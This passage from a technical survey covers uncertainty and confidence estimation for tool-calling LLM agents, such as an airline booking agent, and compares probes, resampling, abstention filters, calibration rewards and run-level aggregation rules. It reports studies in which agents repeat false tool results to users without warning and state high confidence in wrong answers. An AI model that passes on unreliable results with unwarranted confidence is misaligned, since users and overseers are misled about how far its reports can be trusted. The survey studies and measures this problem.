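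These counts depend on which calls we treat as the same. In the example, the entropy over the three outcomes is 1.30 bits. If half of the six calls for 17 October list the date before the booking number, a program that compares raw text counts four outcomes, and the entropy rises to 1.90 bits although the agent is no less certain. Ye and colleagues therefore parsed each call into a syntax tree, which removes differences in spacing and argument order, and grouped samples with matching trees. This improved the methods that use several samples. But resampling, which takes ten times as much computation, still had no clear advantage over the probabilities from a single call.

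Two calls can be equivalent even if their trees don't match. The tool might accept both "2026-10-17" and "17 October 2026", or notify the customer by default, so that requesting a notification changes nothing. Cancelling and rebooking may have the same result as changing the booking, if the fare rules permit it. Bouchard and Chauhan note that comparing only the types of action ignores arguments and may penalise valid alternatives. A change to 10 October would count as agreeing with a change to 17 October, while cancelling and rebooking for 17 October would count as disagreeing with it.

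Two calls with identical text may also have different effects. Charging the card £60 a second time is a mistake if the first charge was right, and a flight change that would have worked this morning may fail now that the last seat is gone. Two calls are equivalent after a given history only if executing either one from the resulting state would leave the same bookings and payments and return the same relevant information. Testing this requires a simulator or a copy of the database, which many agents don't have.

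Equivalent calls affect the labels as well as the estimates, because strict matching marks valid alternatives as errors. Subramani and colleagues counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. Healy and colleagues standardised names and arguments before comparing calls, but they concede that it is still difficult to judge whether calls are equivalent when their text differs.

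### Stated confidence before and after a tool call

The simplest method is to ask the model whether its call is right. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, this self-assessment did worse than every token score. Han and colleagues tried using the model's stated confidence to decide when UALA should search. Over 500 questions, UALA made 29 tool calls when the confidence needed to skip a search was 0.1, 97 when it was 0.7, and 1,109 when it was 0.9. Many stated values apparently lay between 0.7 and 0.9, which made it hard to set a useful threshold.

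Using a tool also changes the confidence a model states. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence tools such as web search, which return information of uncertain quality, from verification tools such as a code interpreter, which run something and report the result. They compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in three conditions: answering without tools, using tools when prompted, and using tools after reinforcement learning (training by reward). They then averaged the model's stated confidence in its wrong answers, using only the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

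| Task and tool | No tool | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, while code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search nearly always returns something, which the model takes for support, while faulty code produces an error message. This explanation is plausible, but the tool and the type of task changed together, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. Prompted code use also cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%, and some of the drop in confidence may have been a response to code that kept failing. The lowest average confidence in wrong answers was still 0.868.

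The airline's tools do not belong entirely to either group. `change_flight` returns an error if the flight doesn't exist, but it confirms a change to an existing flight whether or not the customer wanted that flight. The confirmation is therefore evidence only that the call executed.

### Classifiers on the model's internal states

A classifier can score a tool call using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, instead of the model's output. ProbeCal (Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early calibration method, used both records of past executions and probes on embeddings, which are numerical representations of text.

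Healy and colleagues trained a small neural network to label each tool call right or wrong from the model's final-layer hidden states at the start of the tool's name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket. The calls came from agents for calculation, finance, health, sustainability and shopping, running on three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For comparison, they also sampled each call three times and checked whether the samples agreed on the tool and arguments.

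| Model | Wrong calls caught by classifier | Wrong calls caught by resampling | Accuracy of classifier | Accuracy of resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 79% | 86% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 73% | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 45% | 74% | 94% |

Healy and colleagues report higher recall for their classifier than for resampling on all three models, but they average the classifier's recall over right and wrong calls and give resampling's for wrong calls alone. On wrong calls, the classifier had higher recall only with Qwen-7B, where two out of three calls it flagged were right. Labelling every Qwen call as right would have given 83% accuracy, more than the classifier's 74%. The comparison is also rough because the resampling figures for Llama imply that about 24% of calls were wrong, against 43% in the classifier's results. The classifier's results may also include training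 examples, since for two models they cover as many calls as the whole dataset, although the design reserved only a fifth for testing. The classifier's real advantage is speed, as it needs no extra samples.

Subramani and colleagues use the earlier layers too. Their method, MICE, decodes the text the model would have produced had it stopped at each layer, and measures how similar that text is to the final call. The idea is that a call that takes shape gradually may deserve more trust than one that changes in the last few layers. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, combines these similarities with the product of the token probabilities. They trained it on 1,500 calls to 50 tools and tested it on 750 more.

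Each method's score was its average value per drafted call, with 1 for executing a correct call, 0 for not executing, and −9 for executing a wrong one. Acting on raw token probabilities scored between −0.32 and −1.53 across the three Llama models. Recalibrated probabilities scored 0.000, the same as never executing anything. MICE scored between 0.013 and 0.024 because its estimates allowed a few calls to be executed at a net gain, though the gain was not statistically significant for the smallest model. On tools absent from its training data, MICE did no better than recalibrated token probabilities. It also can't run on most commercial models, because their providers do not expose the hidden states.

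### Filtering out doubtful calls

*The "I Don't Know" Filter* (Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that combines several of these signals to decide when an agent should decline to act. The agent generates two to five versions of a call, and a random forest estimates the group's uncertainty from differences in the text, the token probabilities and the hidden states. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the filter replaces the call with "I don't know". The paper scores the filter by (C − I)/N, where C is the number of right calls, I the number of wrong calls and N the total, with abstentions counting as zero. Executing a call with calibrated confidence c adds 2c − 1 to the numerator on average, so it raises the expected score whenever c exceeds 0.5. To match the threshold of 0.9 for the irreversible flight change, the score would have to subtract 9 points for each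 wrong call instead of 1.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on APIGen, a set of 10,000 synthetic requests, the filter raised the score from 0.342 to 0.541, which means it removed about 20 more wrong calls than right ones for every 100 calls. Text differences alone raised the score to 0.453, adding token probabilities raised it to 0.532, and adding hidden states contributed only another 0.009. On BFCL's simple Python requests, the full filter raised the score only slightly, from 0.710 to 0.743, and using text differences alone lowered it to 0.685. On Java requests, the score rose from −0.100 to −0.010, which is still slightly worse than never calling a tool.

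Broecker and colleagues made the training questions by rewording BFCL requests, so four of the eight test sets share their functions and expected calls with the training data. The result on APIGen, which is not one of the four, is better evidence that the filter works on new requests. A filter trained on one model's calls also worked on the other two models' calls, usually slightly less well, but all three models had only about 3 to 4 billion parameters.

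### Training a model to state better confidence

The methods so far leave the model as it is. Xuan and colleagues instead trained search agents to state a confidence q along with each answer, and rewarded both accuracy and calibration. One of their rewards subtracts a Brier penalty, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

R = y − λ(q − y)²

For a given chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, so the reward favors honest reporting. But with λ = 1, the average reward for honest reporting is p², so improving p from 0.1 to 0.2 raises it by only 0.03. This weak incentive to improve on hard questions may be why calibration improved at the expense of accuracy. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Accuracy dropped in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

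The reward that Xuan and colleagues prefer gives a right answer 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one −β₂q², so every right answer scores higher than any wrong one. On HotpotQA, it reduced the same model's ECE from 0.699 to 0.286, raised AUROC from 0.599 to 0.688, and raised accuracy slightly, from 27.4% to 29.2%. If β₁ and β₂ both equal 1/2, this reward is exactly 1.5 times the Brier reward with λ = 1/3, which they tested separately and which also scores every right answer above any wrong one. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the q that maximizes expected reward is no longer p.

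Training helped with code tools too, but on AIME 2024 the ECE fell only from 0.692 to 0.573. The models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and Xuan and colleagues do not know whether the pattern holds for larger ones. The reward also depends on the final answer, so it does not directly train an agent to recognize which of its calls to doubt. Lin and colleagues describe a method that targets the decision to call a tool by rewarding calls when the model is uncertain and direct answers when it is confident.

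### Confident calls that are still wrong

Suppose the customer meant 10 October, but the model always reads "Saturday" as the day after her original flight. The date tokens have high probabilities, all ten samples agree, the call fits the schema and the tool confirms the change. Only information from outside the call, such as the customer's answer to a question, could reveal the mistake. Consistent errors like this are common enough to matter. In experiments by Healy and colleagues, resampling missed 21% of wrong calls by GPT-OSS-20B and 55% of those by Qwen-7B.

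A call can also correctly carry out a wrong plan. If the customer has a connecting flight on Friday evening, moving her first flight to Saturday makes her miss the connection, even though the agent chose the right tool and filled in every argument as she asked. Most calls in these studies answer a single request that has a known reference call, so they contain few errors of this kind.

The models in these experiments had at most 20 billion parameters, except for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B in UALA. Stronger models probably make fewer formatting mistakes and choose the wrong tool less often. If so, a larger share of their errors will be plausible but wrong arguments and faulty plans, which the signals from a single call detect least well.

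## Allowing for unreliable tool outputs and feedback

An agent can make the right tool call and still get false information, for example when an airline's database returns an out-of-date fare. Token probabilities, resampling and self-assessment measure how confident the model is given what it has read, and that confidence may not drop when what it has read is wrong.

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and the agent completes the task in 95% of runs with good data and 10% of runs with bad data. Then:

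P(success) = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865

If the agent's confidence reflects only how well it handles good data, it will report 0.95, which is 8.5 points too high. Better reasoning can't fully close the gap, because even an agent that never erred on good data would succeed only 91% of the time.

Bad data also makes it harder to tell failures from successes. In this example, 13.5% of runs fail, and two-thirds of those failures involve bad data. A score that detects every mistake the agent makes on good data but can't detect bad data would rate two-thirds of the failures the same as the successes. Its AUROC would therefore be 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.67.

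### How observations go wrong

*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) sorts the noise found in logs of real interactions into user noise and tool noise, and divides tool noise into execution failures, incomplete responses and misleading signals. An execution failure is often the easiest to handle, because the agent sees an error message and can try again. An incomplete response can look normal. If a list of flights is missing its last page, the agent may wrongly conclude that Saturday has no seats.

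*AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists two failures that are harder to notice, but only as possible additions to the benchmark. In a silent no-op, a tool reports success without changing anything. With a stale resource, the tool returns an old copy of the data.

Users can be wrong too. The customer may say her ticket is flexible when it isn't, or that she has switched off airplane mode when she has switched off Wi-Fi. When an agent gets contradictory results, such as two prices for the same seat, it can at least tell that something is wrong, though not which price to believe.

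### Whether agents become less confident

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with a web search, a code executor and a sub-agent (a second language model that summarised documents). They changed only the part of each tool's reply that affected the answer. For example, they edited search results so that a former German chancellor appeared to be the current one. The table shows how often the agent's final answer contained the false content, averaged over the models. The last column covers only items the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

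| Tool | All items | Items the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, accepted about half of the false search results in a smaller test. Six models also attempted 54 tasks that required both a retrieved fact and a calculation. Their mean accuracy was about 98% when both tools returned correct results and between 20% and 26% when both returned wrong ones, so the invented figures of 95% and 10% are plausible.

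*ToolGate* (2026) found a lower rate in agents that use tools to interpret images. Wrong tool outputs overturned a correct prediction in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%), according to labels from another model. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found, across 15,456 test cases, that agents with high success rates under normal conditions did much worse under disturbances, especially disturbances to the tool's output.

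Yang and colleagues checked whether agents warned the user, but did not record stated confidence. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content came with a warning. Yet in the code runs where two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. A confidence score based only on the final answer could miss these conflicts.

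In studies that measured agents' stated confidence directly, it mostly did not fall when tool outputs were unreliable. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one false article at the top of an agent's search results. Accuracy collapsed for every frontier model tested, even though the agents could still reach truthful sources. Their stated confidence stayed high, and they used their tools about as often as before.

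Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found a similar pattern in small open models that answered questions from retrieved passages. When they added two passages supporting a wrong answer to one that supported the right answer, confidence stayed about the same and calibration got much worse. Adding two irrelevant passages raised average confidence. These models answered in a single turn, so the result may not carry over to agents that can search again. But it fits Xuan and colleagues' earlier finding that search raises confidence in wrong answers.

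### Adding the tool's uncertainty

Most comparisons of confidence scores for agents don't measure observation uncertainty. Oh and colleagues include it in their formula, but their pilot on τ²-bench averaged only the uncertainty of the agent's actions. They suggest an auxiliary model could estimate how likely each observation is. Ye and colleagues' comparison of function-calling scores ends before any tool returns an output.

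Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, do include the tool, for a system that makes one call and then answers. Let x be the question, a the tool call, z the tool's output and y the answer. They assume that the call affects the answer only through the tool's output:

p(y, z, a | x) = p(a | x) × p(z | a) × p(y | z, x)

The entropy of the answer is then:

H(y | x) = H(a | x) + H(z | a) + H(y | z, x) − H(a | x, y) − H(z | x, y, a)

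The first three terms measure the uncertainty about which call the model will write, what the tool will return, and how the model will answer given that output. The last two subtract uncertainty that doesn't affect the answer. For example, if the model ignores the tool's output, the answer reveals nothing about that output, so H(z | x, y, a) equals H(z | a) and the two terms cancel.

The subtracted terms are hard to compute because they require a sum over every call the model might have written. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy therefore propose a "strong tool approximation", which rests on two further assumptions. The first is that the tool's output nearly determines the answer and the answer nearly reveals the output, which makes H(z | x, y, a) close to zero. The second is that the question already contains everything the model needs to write the call. Knowing the answer then adds nothing, and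 H(a | x) cancels H(a | x, y). What remains is:

H(y | x) ≈ H(y | z, x) + H(z | a)

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to "standard fare" and 0.1 to "basic fare", and the agent always repeats the label the classifier returns. The model's own term is zero and the tool's term is 0.47 bits. Without the tool's term, this case would look the same as one in which the classifier was certain.

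To test the approximation, Lymperopoulos and Sarathy built two sets of 150 questions from classification datasets, one about iris flowers and one about diabetes. A typical iris question gives a flower's measurements and asks which of two collectors would want it. The tool was a look-up table with artificial noise. For half the samples it picked a class at random, and for the other half it gave the correct class a high probability. A third set had 150 yes-or-no questions and used a document retriever instead of the look-up table.

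The table shows AUROCs averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The answer's entropy is semantic, so answers with the same meaning count as one.

| Score | Iris | Diabetes | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's entropy alone | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Tool's entropy alone | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Sum of the two | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Full formula | 0.71 | 0.65 | – |

The sum clearly beat the answer's entropy alone, but most of that improvement came from the tool's entropy. On the diabetes questions with Mistral-7B, the sum scored 0.782 and the tool's entropy alone scored 0.781. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy omit the tool-only score from the short version they published at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. Each of the two classification sets had only 120 test questions, so the sum's remaining advantage may be partly due to chance. The full formula probably did worse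 because they had to estimate the subtracted terms from only 30 questions.

The test also favoured the method because the tool's entropy correctly described its noise. The approximation can't detect a predictable error, such as a stale fare that the database returns every time. The experiments covered a single round of tool use, and Lymperopoulos and Sarathy expect the approximation to degrade over several rounds as errors accumulate.

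### What plain text leaves out

If a tool can supply a calibrated probability r that its output is right, the agent can use r directly in the first calculation. With the same success rates as before, run confidence is 0.95r + 0.10(1 − r), which is 0.94 when r is 0.99 and 0.61 when r is 0.6. But if the tool returns only "standard fare", the agent can't tell these two cases apart.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that this loss occurs at almost every handoff between the parts of an agent system. Suppose a model chooses between three search queries, giving them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. It sends the first query both times, so the search tool receives identical text whether the choice was nearly certain or close to a three-way tie. Any score computed from that text alone must be the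 same in both cases. Shi and colleagues call this "confidence laundering" because a doubtful decision becomes a well-formed query or answer that the next component relies on too heavily.

The argument holds if a later component sees only the text of the query, but it may have more to work with. It can compare the results with the original question, or run the first model again and see whether the query changes. In this example, passing on a single number would also be enough to preserve the difference between 0.95 and 0.36. Shi and colleagues object that one number can't show why a decision is doubtful, and therefore whether to ask the user, search again or try another tool. They propose passing on part of the model's hidden state along with the text.

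They tested this with the small model Qwen-1.5B on HotpotQA questions, which it had to answer by searching the web. They sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and labelled the question as high or low uncertainty by how widely the answers varied. They then tried to predict the label from what one component might pass to the next.

| What the next component receives | AUROC | Accuracy |
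|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and a numerical score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and a description of the doubt | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and hidden state | 0.874 | 0.893 |

The hidden state gave the highest accuracy. Shi and colleagues report high-uncertainty rates of 77% to 82% across the three difficulty levels. If they used the same threshold for this test, labelling every question as high uncertainty would give a baseline accuracy of about 79%, which only the hidden state would clearly beat.

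These results show that the hidden state contains information about how much the model's answers vary, but not that a second agent would use it to verify or retry at the right moments, or complete more tasks. Shi and colleagues also report that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in later components for every model they tested. However, they compared having a signal with having none, so this doesn't establish that a hidden state works better than a number. For now, the remedy is supported mostly by argument rather than experiment. It also requires access to the model's internals and a second model that can read them, which rules out many commercial systems. And a hidden state mainly reflects the model's own doubt, which may be slight if a stale record looks normal.

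An agent may make little use of information about reliability even when it receives it. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and told six models to consider them. The models adopted the false content 75.4% of the time without labels, 73.7% with a stated reliability of 0.95, 71.5% with 0.10, and 70.3% with the word "Low". In a separate test with the code executor, simple classifiers on the hidden states of three models distinguished false outputs from correct ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.993, yet the models often reported the false output anyway. It seems safer for the program that runs the agent to combine the probabilities itself than to rely on the model to do so from a label.

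### Checking an observation

An agent that doubts an observation can query the tool again. Suppose the question is whether a fare allows changes, and each call is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, both calls are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. When the two calls agree, the probability that they are right is:

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

If both calls read the same stale record, the second always repeats the first, so their agreement adds no evidence and the probability that the answer is correct stays at 0.90. If the errors are only partly correlated, with correlation ρ, the probability after agreement is (0.81 + 0.09ρ) / (0.82 + 0.18ρ), which is 0.94 when ρ = 0.5.

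In the first calculation, two independent calls that agree would raise the chance of success from 86.5% to about 94%. But independent calls would disagree 18% of the time, and the agent would then need other evidence if nothing else favours either answer. Planning with an explicit belief extends this updating to a whole run. Agreement raises the agent's stated confidence even when the errors aren't independent, so that confidence may be unjustified. Repeating a query helps with random faults such as a timeout or a truncated page, but for a stale record the agent needs a source that doesn't draw on the same copy. Two websites may not be independent if both took the fare from the same feed.

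Prompting a model to double-check tool results may achieve little when errors persist. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. Adoption of false content fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, from 39.0% to 35.2% for the sub-agent and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. The benefit for search may have been small because each question had one fixed false answer, which another search was likely to return again. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption further for search and the sub-agent, but it also made them reject some correct results, and accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

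Training has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues used preference training to reward a model for resisting false results. In their best reported case, adoption of false results fell by 4.7 points, but accuracy with correct results also fell by 1.7 points. Liu and colleagues trained models on about 2,000 examples to judge retrieved passages before stating a confidence, and reported that ECE improved by 10.9% on the type of data used in training and 8.0% on other data. One of their rules is that a model should fall back on its own knowledge when passages conflict. This may work for trivia, but not for facts the model never learned, such as which fare a customer bought.

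After an action that changes something, the agent can check the result instead of relying on the confirmation. For example, after calling `change_flight`, it can look up the booking to see whether the date is now 17 October. Suppose 5% of confirmations are for changes that were never made, and the look-up detects 90% of these failures and never reports a failure when the change was made. If the look-up shows the new date, the chance that nothing changed falls from 5% to 0.005 / 0.955, or about 0.5%.

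That figure depends on the look-up reading the live booking. If it reads an old copy, it may still show Friday after a successful change. An agent that then repeats the whole procedure could charge the customer twice.

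## Combining step scores into a score for the run

An agent that scores each of its steps still needs one number for the whole run, for instance to decide whether a person should check the result. An aggregation rule is a formula that combines the step scores into that number. The simplest rules, such as the mean, treat all steps alike. More elaborate ones give some steps more weight, depending on what happened at or before them.

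### Four fixed rules on one run

Suppose the airline agent takes five steps. It looks up the booking (confidence 0.98), reads the fare rules (0.97), searches for Saturday flights (0.96), changes the flight (0.50) and charges the card (0.99). The 0.50 reflects doubt about which Saturday the customer meant. A second, steady run has a confidence of 0.85 at each of its five steps.

| Rule | Run with one doubtful step | Steady run |
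|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Last step | 0.99 | 0.85 |

A person who checks every run scoring below 0.8 would check neither run using the mean or the last step's score, only the doubtful run using the minimum, and both runs using the product. The last step's score works worst here because charging the card is easy whichever Saturday the agent has booked. Using it makes sense only if it is a forecast for the whole task.

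The rules are easier to compare if each confidence cₜ is written as an uncertainty, uₜ = −log cₜ, which is 0 when the confidence is 1. The product of the confidences then corresponds to the sum of the uncertainties, and the minimum confidence to the largest uncertainty. Oh and colleagues point out that the sum is at least as large as the maximum, which is at least as large as any weighted average. They also note that process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, already use the product and the minimum.

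Run length affects each rule differently. The product shrinks with every step, which adds to its problems with dependent steps and repaired errors. The mean of a long run barely changes when one step is doubtful. For example, 19 steps at 0.98 and one at 0.50 average 0.96. The minimum tends to fall as a run gets longer because there are more chances of a low score. If each step independently has a 5% chance of scoring below 0.6, 23% of five-step runs and 92% of 50-step runs will contain at least one such score.

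These effects can distort an evaluation because failing agents often loop until their step budget runs out. A score that merely rises with the number of steps may therefore separate failures from successes without containing information about what went wrong. An obvious check is to rank the runs by length alone, much as Ye and colleagues used the length of a tool call as a baseline. The main comparisons for the four methods below omit this baseline.

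### Averages on τ²-bench

The pilot by Oh and colleagues covered 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, with Kimi-K2.5 simulating the customer. They averaged token scores within each turn and then across turns. The stated confidence, also averaged across turns, referred only to the agent's current action. The table shows each score's AUROC for predicting the outcome of the run.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
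|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

With this many runs, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.05 in the first three rows and much larger in the last. The rank correlation between score and outcome was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks.

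Oh and colleagues also plotted how uncertainty changed during the runs. The curves for successful and failed runs largely overlapped, and in the telecom domain uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. An agent may write more predictable text once it has settled on a wrong diagnosis, though the pilot did not test this.

They blame averaging, which treats steps that gather information the same as steps that commit to a change. They may be right, but they did not try another rule on the same runs, so the weak results could equally come from the step scores themselves.

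### SAUP: weighting steps by the agent's situation

SAUP, short for situation awareness uncertainty propagation, is an early attempt to weight the steps. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give the formula as:

U(run) = √[(1/N) × Σᵢ (WᵢUᵢ)²]

Here N is the number of steps, Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, and Wᵢ is its situational weight. Uᵢ is the average negative log probability of the tokens in the agent's reasoning and action, though another step score could be used instead. The implementation also adds a term for numerical stability.

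Squaring gives large uncertainties more influence. In the run with one doubtful step, the uncertainties are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.69 and 0.01, using natural logarithms. Their mean is 0.16, the same as in the steady run. With every weight set to 1, the root mean square is 0.31 for the doubtful run and still 0.16 for the steady one. Changing the weights can enlarge or remove this difference. The doubtful run's score rises to 0.62 if the flight change has a weight of 2 and falls to 0.16 if the weight is 0.5.

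The basic weight is a sum of two distances, W = Dₐ + Dₒ. Dₐ is the distance between the original question and everything the agent has thought, done and observed so far, and is meant to detect drift. Dₒ is the distance between the agent's action and the observation that follows. Zhao and colleagues measure both with the inverse of a score from RoBERTa, a small language model trained to answer questions about a text. These distances only roughly approximate the agent's situation. If the agent changes a flight to the wrong Saturday, the confirmation repeats the date in the call, so Dₒ would probably be small at the step that went wrong.

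The learned variant passes the distances through a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of measurements by assuming that each state depends on the one before. Its three states are a correct path, a moderate deviation and a large deviation. People must label the states of example steps to train the model.

Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on agents that looked up information to answer questions from HotpotQA, MMLU and StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several facts. The agents ran on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. They compared SAUP with five baselines that score the uncertainty of a single step. Its largest lead over the best baseline was 0.20 AUROC, for Llama 3 70B on StrategyQA with the plain distance weights. A separate comparison with unweighted rules shows where the gains come from. The AUROCs below are averages over the three models.

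| Rule | HotpotQA | MMLU | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final step only (normalised entropy) | 0.690 | 0.580 | 0.607 |
| Mean of all steps | 0.717 | 0.609 | 0.633 |
| Root mean square, no weights | 0.742 | 0.617 | 0.645 |
| SAUP, distance weights | 0.754 | 0.634 | 0.790 |
| SAUP, learned weights | 0.768 | 0.644 | 0.793 |

On HotpotQA and MMLU, most of the improvement came from including all the steps, and the distance weights added less than 0.02. The weights made a large difference only on StrategyQA, where the test had just 229 questions. The hand-labelled variant was barely better than plain distances, and with GPT-4o on HotpotQA it scored slightly below an unweighted mean.

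Dividing by N stops the score from growing directly with run length, but the weights may still depend on length, because Dₐ compares the question with a history that grows at each step. Zhao and colleagues link SAUP's larger gains to difficult questions that need longer runs. The ACL conference version, *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), also claims AUROC improvements of up to 20%. These results may not carry over to other tasks, since adapted SAUP-style scores did worse than a simple rule in a 2026 comparison.

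### UProp: doubt inherited from earlier decisions

The date in a tool call can look certain only because the agent chose it earlier in its reasoning, even if that choice amounted to a coin toss. UProp, from Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, adds the earlier doubt back. Let x be the task and yₜ the decision at step t. Then:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ⁻¹ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

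The first term on the right is the intrinsic uncertainty, which remains once the earlier decisions are known. The sum is the extrinsic uncertainty, which the step inherits from those decisions. The sum consists of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one decision reduces uncertainty about another. In the coin-toss example, the tool call has an intrinsic uncertainty of 0 bits and an extrinsic uncertainty of 1 bit.

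Adding these totals over the run counts the same doubt repeatedly. The choice of date contributes 1 bit and the call inherits another, so the sum is 2 bits. But there are only two equally likely runs, so the entropy is 1 bit. Duan and colleagues state that their estimate converges to the entropy of the run, but this example shows that it can't in general. The repetition might still help in ranking runs, since an early doubt that affects many later steps may deserve to count more.

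Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every combination of decisions, so UProp samples paths. At each step the agent generates ten candidate decisions. It selects one at random, carries it out and generates ten more for the next step, until the path ends. It then repeats the whole procedure to obtain ten paths. The estimate of what a later step inherits from the decision yᵢ is:

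−log Σₙ K(d(yᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾, yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾))

Here yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the selected decision, yᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ runs over the candidates at that step, d is a distance between their texts, and K is a function that is largest when the distance is zero. The estimate is low when the candidates closely resemble the selected decision and high when they are scattered.

The later decision yₜ doesn't appear in this expression because an approximation earlier in the derivation makes it cancel. UProp therefore measures how scattered the earlier decision was and treats the later one as dependent on it. If the airline agent is uncertain between two greetings, UProp counts that uncertainty toward the flight change too.

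To keep long paths comparable with short ones, Duan and colleagues normalise the total. Write aₜ for the intrinsic uncertainty at step t and bₜ for the inherited part. The score for one path is:

Σₜ (aₜ + bₜ) / Σₜ (1 + bₜ/aₜ)

Because aₜ + bₜ = aₜ(1 + bₜ/aₜ), this is a weighted average of the intrinsic uncertainties, with weights 1 + bₜ/aₜ. If two steps have intrinsic uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.6 and inherit 0 and 0.6, their weights are 1 and 2 and the score is 1.4/3 ≈ 0.47, compared with a plain mean of 0.40. The score can't exceed the largest intrinsic uncertainty, so extra steps don't automatically raise it, but they tend to shift weight towards later steps, which have more decisions to inherit from.

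Duan and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek-V3, on Linux tasks from AgentBench and multi-step questions from StrategyQA. They compared UProp with seven single-step scores, calculated from the same samples and averaged over the steps. On the Linux tasks, UProp had a mean AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best baseline, predictive entropy. On StrategyQA, the means were 0.628 and 0.593. UProp scored slightly lower than predictive entropy in two of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

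Removing the inherited part on the Linux tasks lowered UProp's mean AUROC by 0.053, to 0.718. This drop overstates what the inherited part adds, because a simple average of predictive entropy, the same quantity UProp uses for intrinsic uncertainty, already reached 0.748. UProp's gain over that average is only about 0.02. Normalisation makes run length an unlikely explanation for this gain, though a length baseline would settle this.

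This is a small gain for the extra work. With the default settings, ten paths of five steps require 500 generated decisions and 50 executed actions, instead of five of each. Some actions, such as charging a customer's card, can't be repeated for each path, so UProp needs a copy of the environment that it can reset. The method also assumes that the earlier decisions fully determine each observation, so it has no term for unreliable tools.

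### TRACER: concentrating on the worst steps

If one bad episode can ruin a run, averaging over all the steps hides it. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each step by the most worrying of four signals and each run mainly by its worst steps.

- **Surprise** is the average negative log probability of the content words. It leaves out common function words, highly predictable tokens and tokens that consist only of digits.
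- **Repetition** compares the agent's turn with its recent turns. It multiplies similarity of meaning by overlap in wording, so that a list of similar items doesn't look like a loop.
- **Tool incoherence** is the difference in meaning between a tool call and the observation it returns.
- **User incoherence** is the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply.

After multiplying the last three by tuned weights, TRACER takes the largest of the four as the step risk, rₜ. The run's score is then:

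(1 − w) × (mean of the worst K steps) + w × (worst step)

K is a fixed fraction of the number of steps, with a minimum of one. If the risks are the earlier uncertainties, with K = 2 and w = 0.5, the run with one doubtful step scores 0.53, because its two worst steps average 0.37 and its worst is 0.69. The steady run still scores 0.16.

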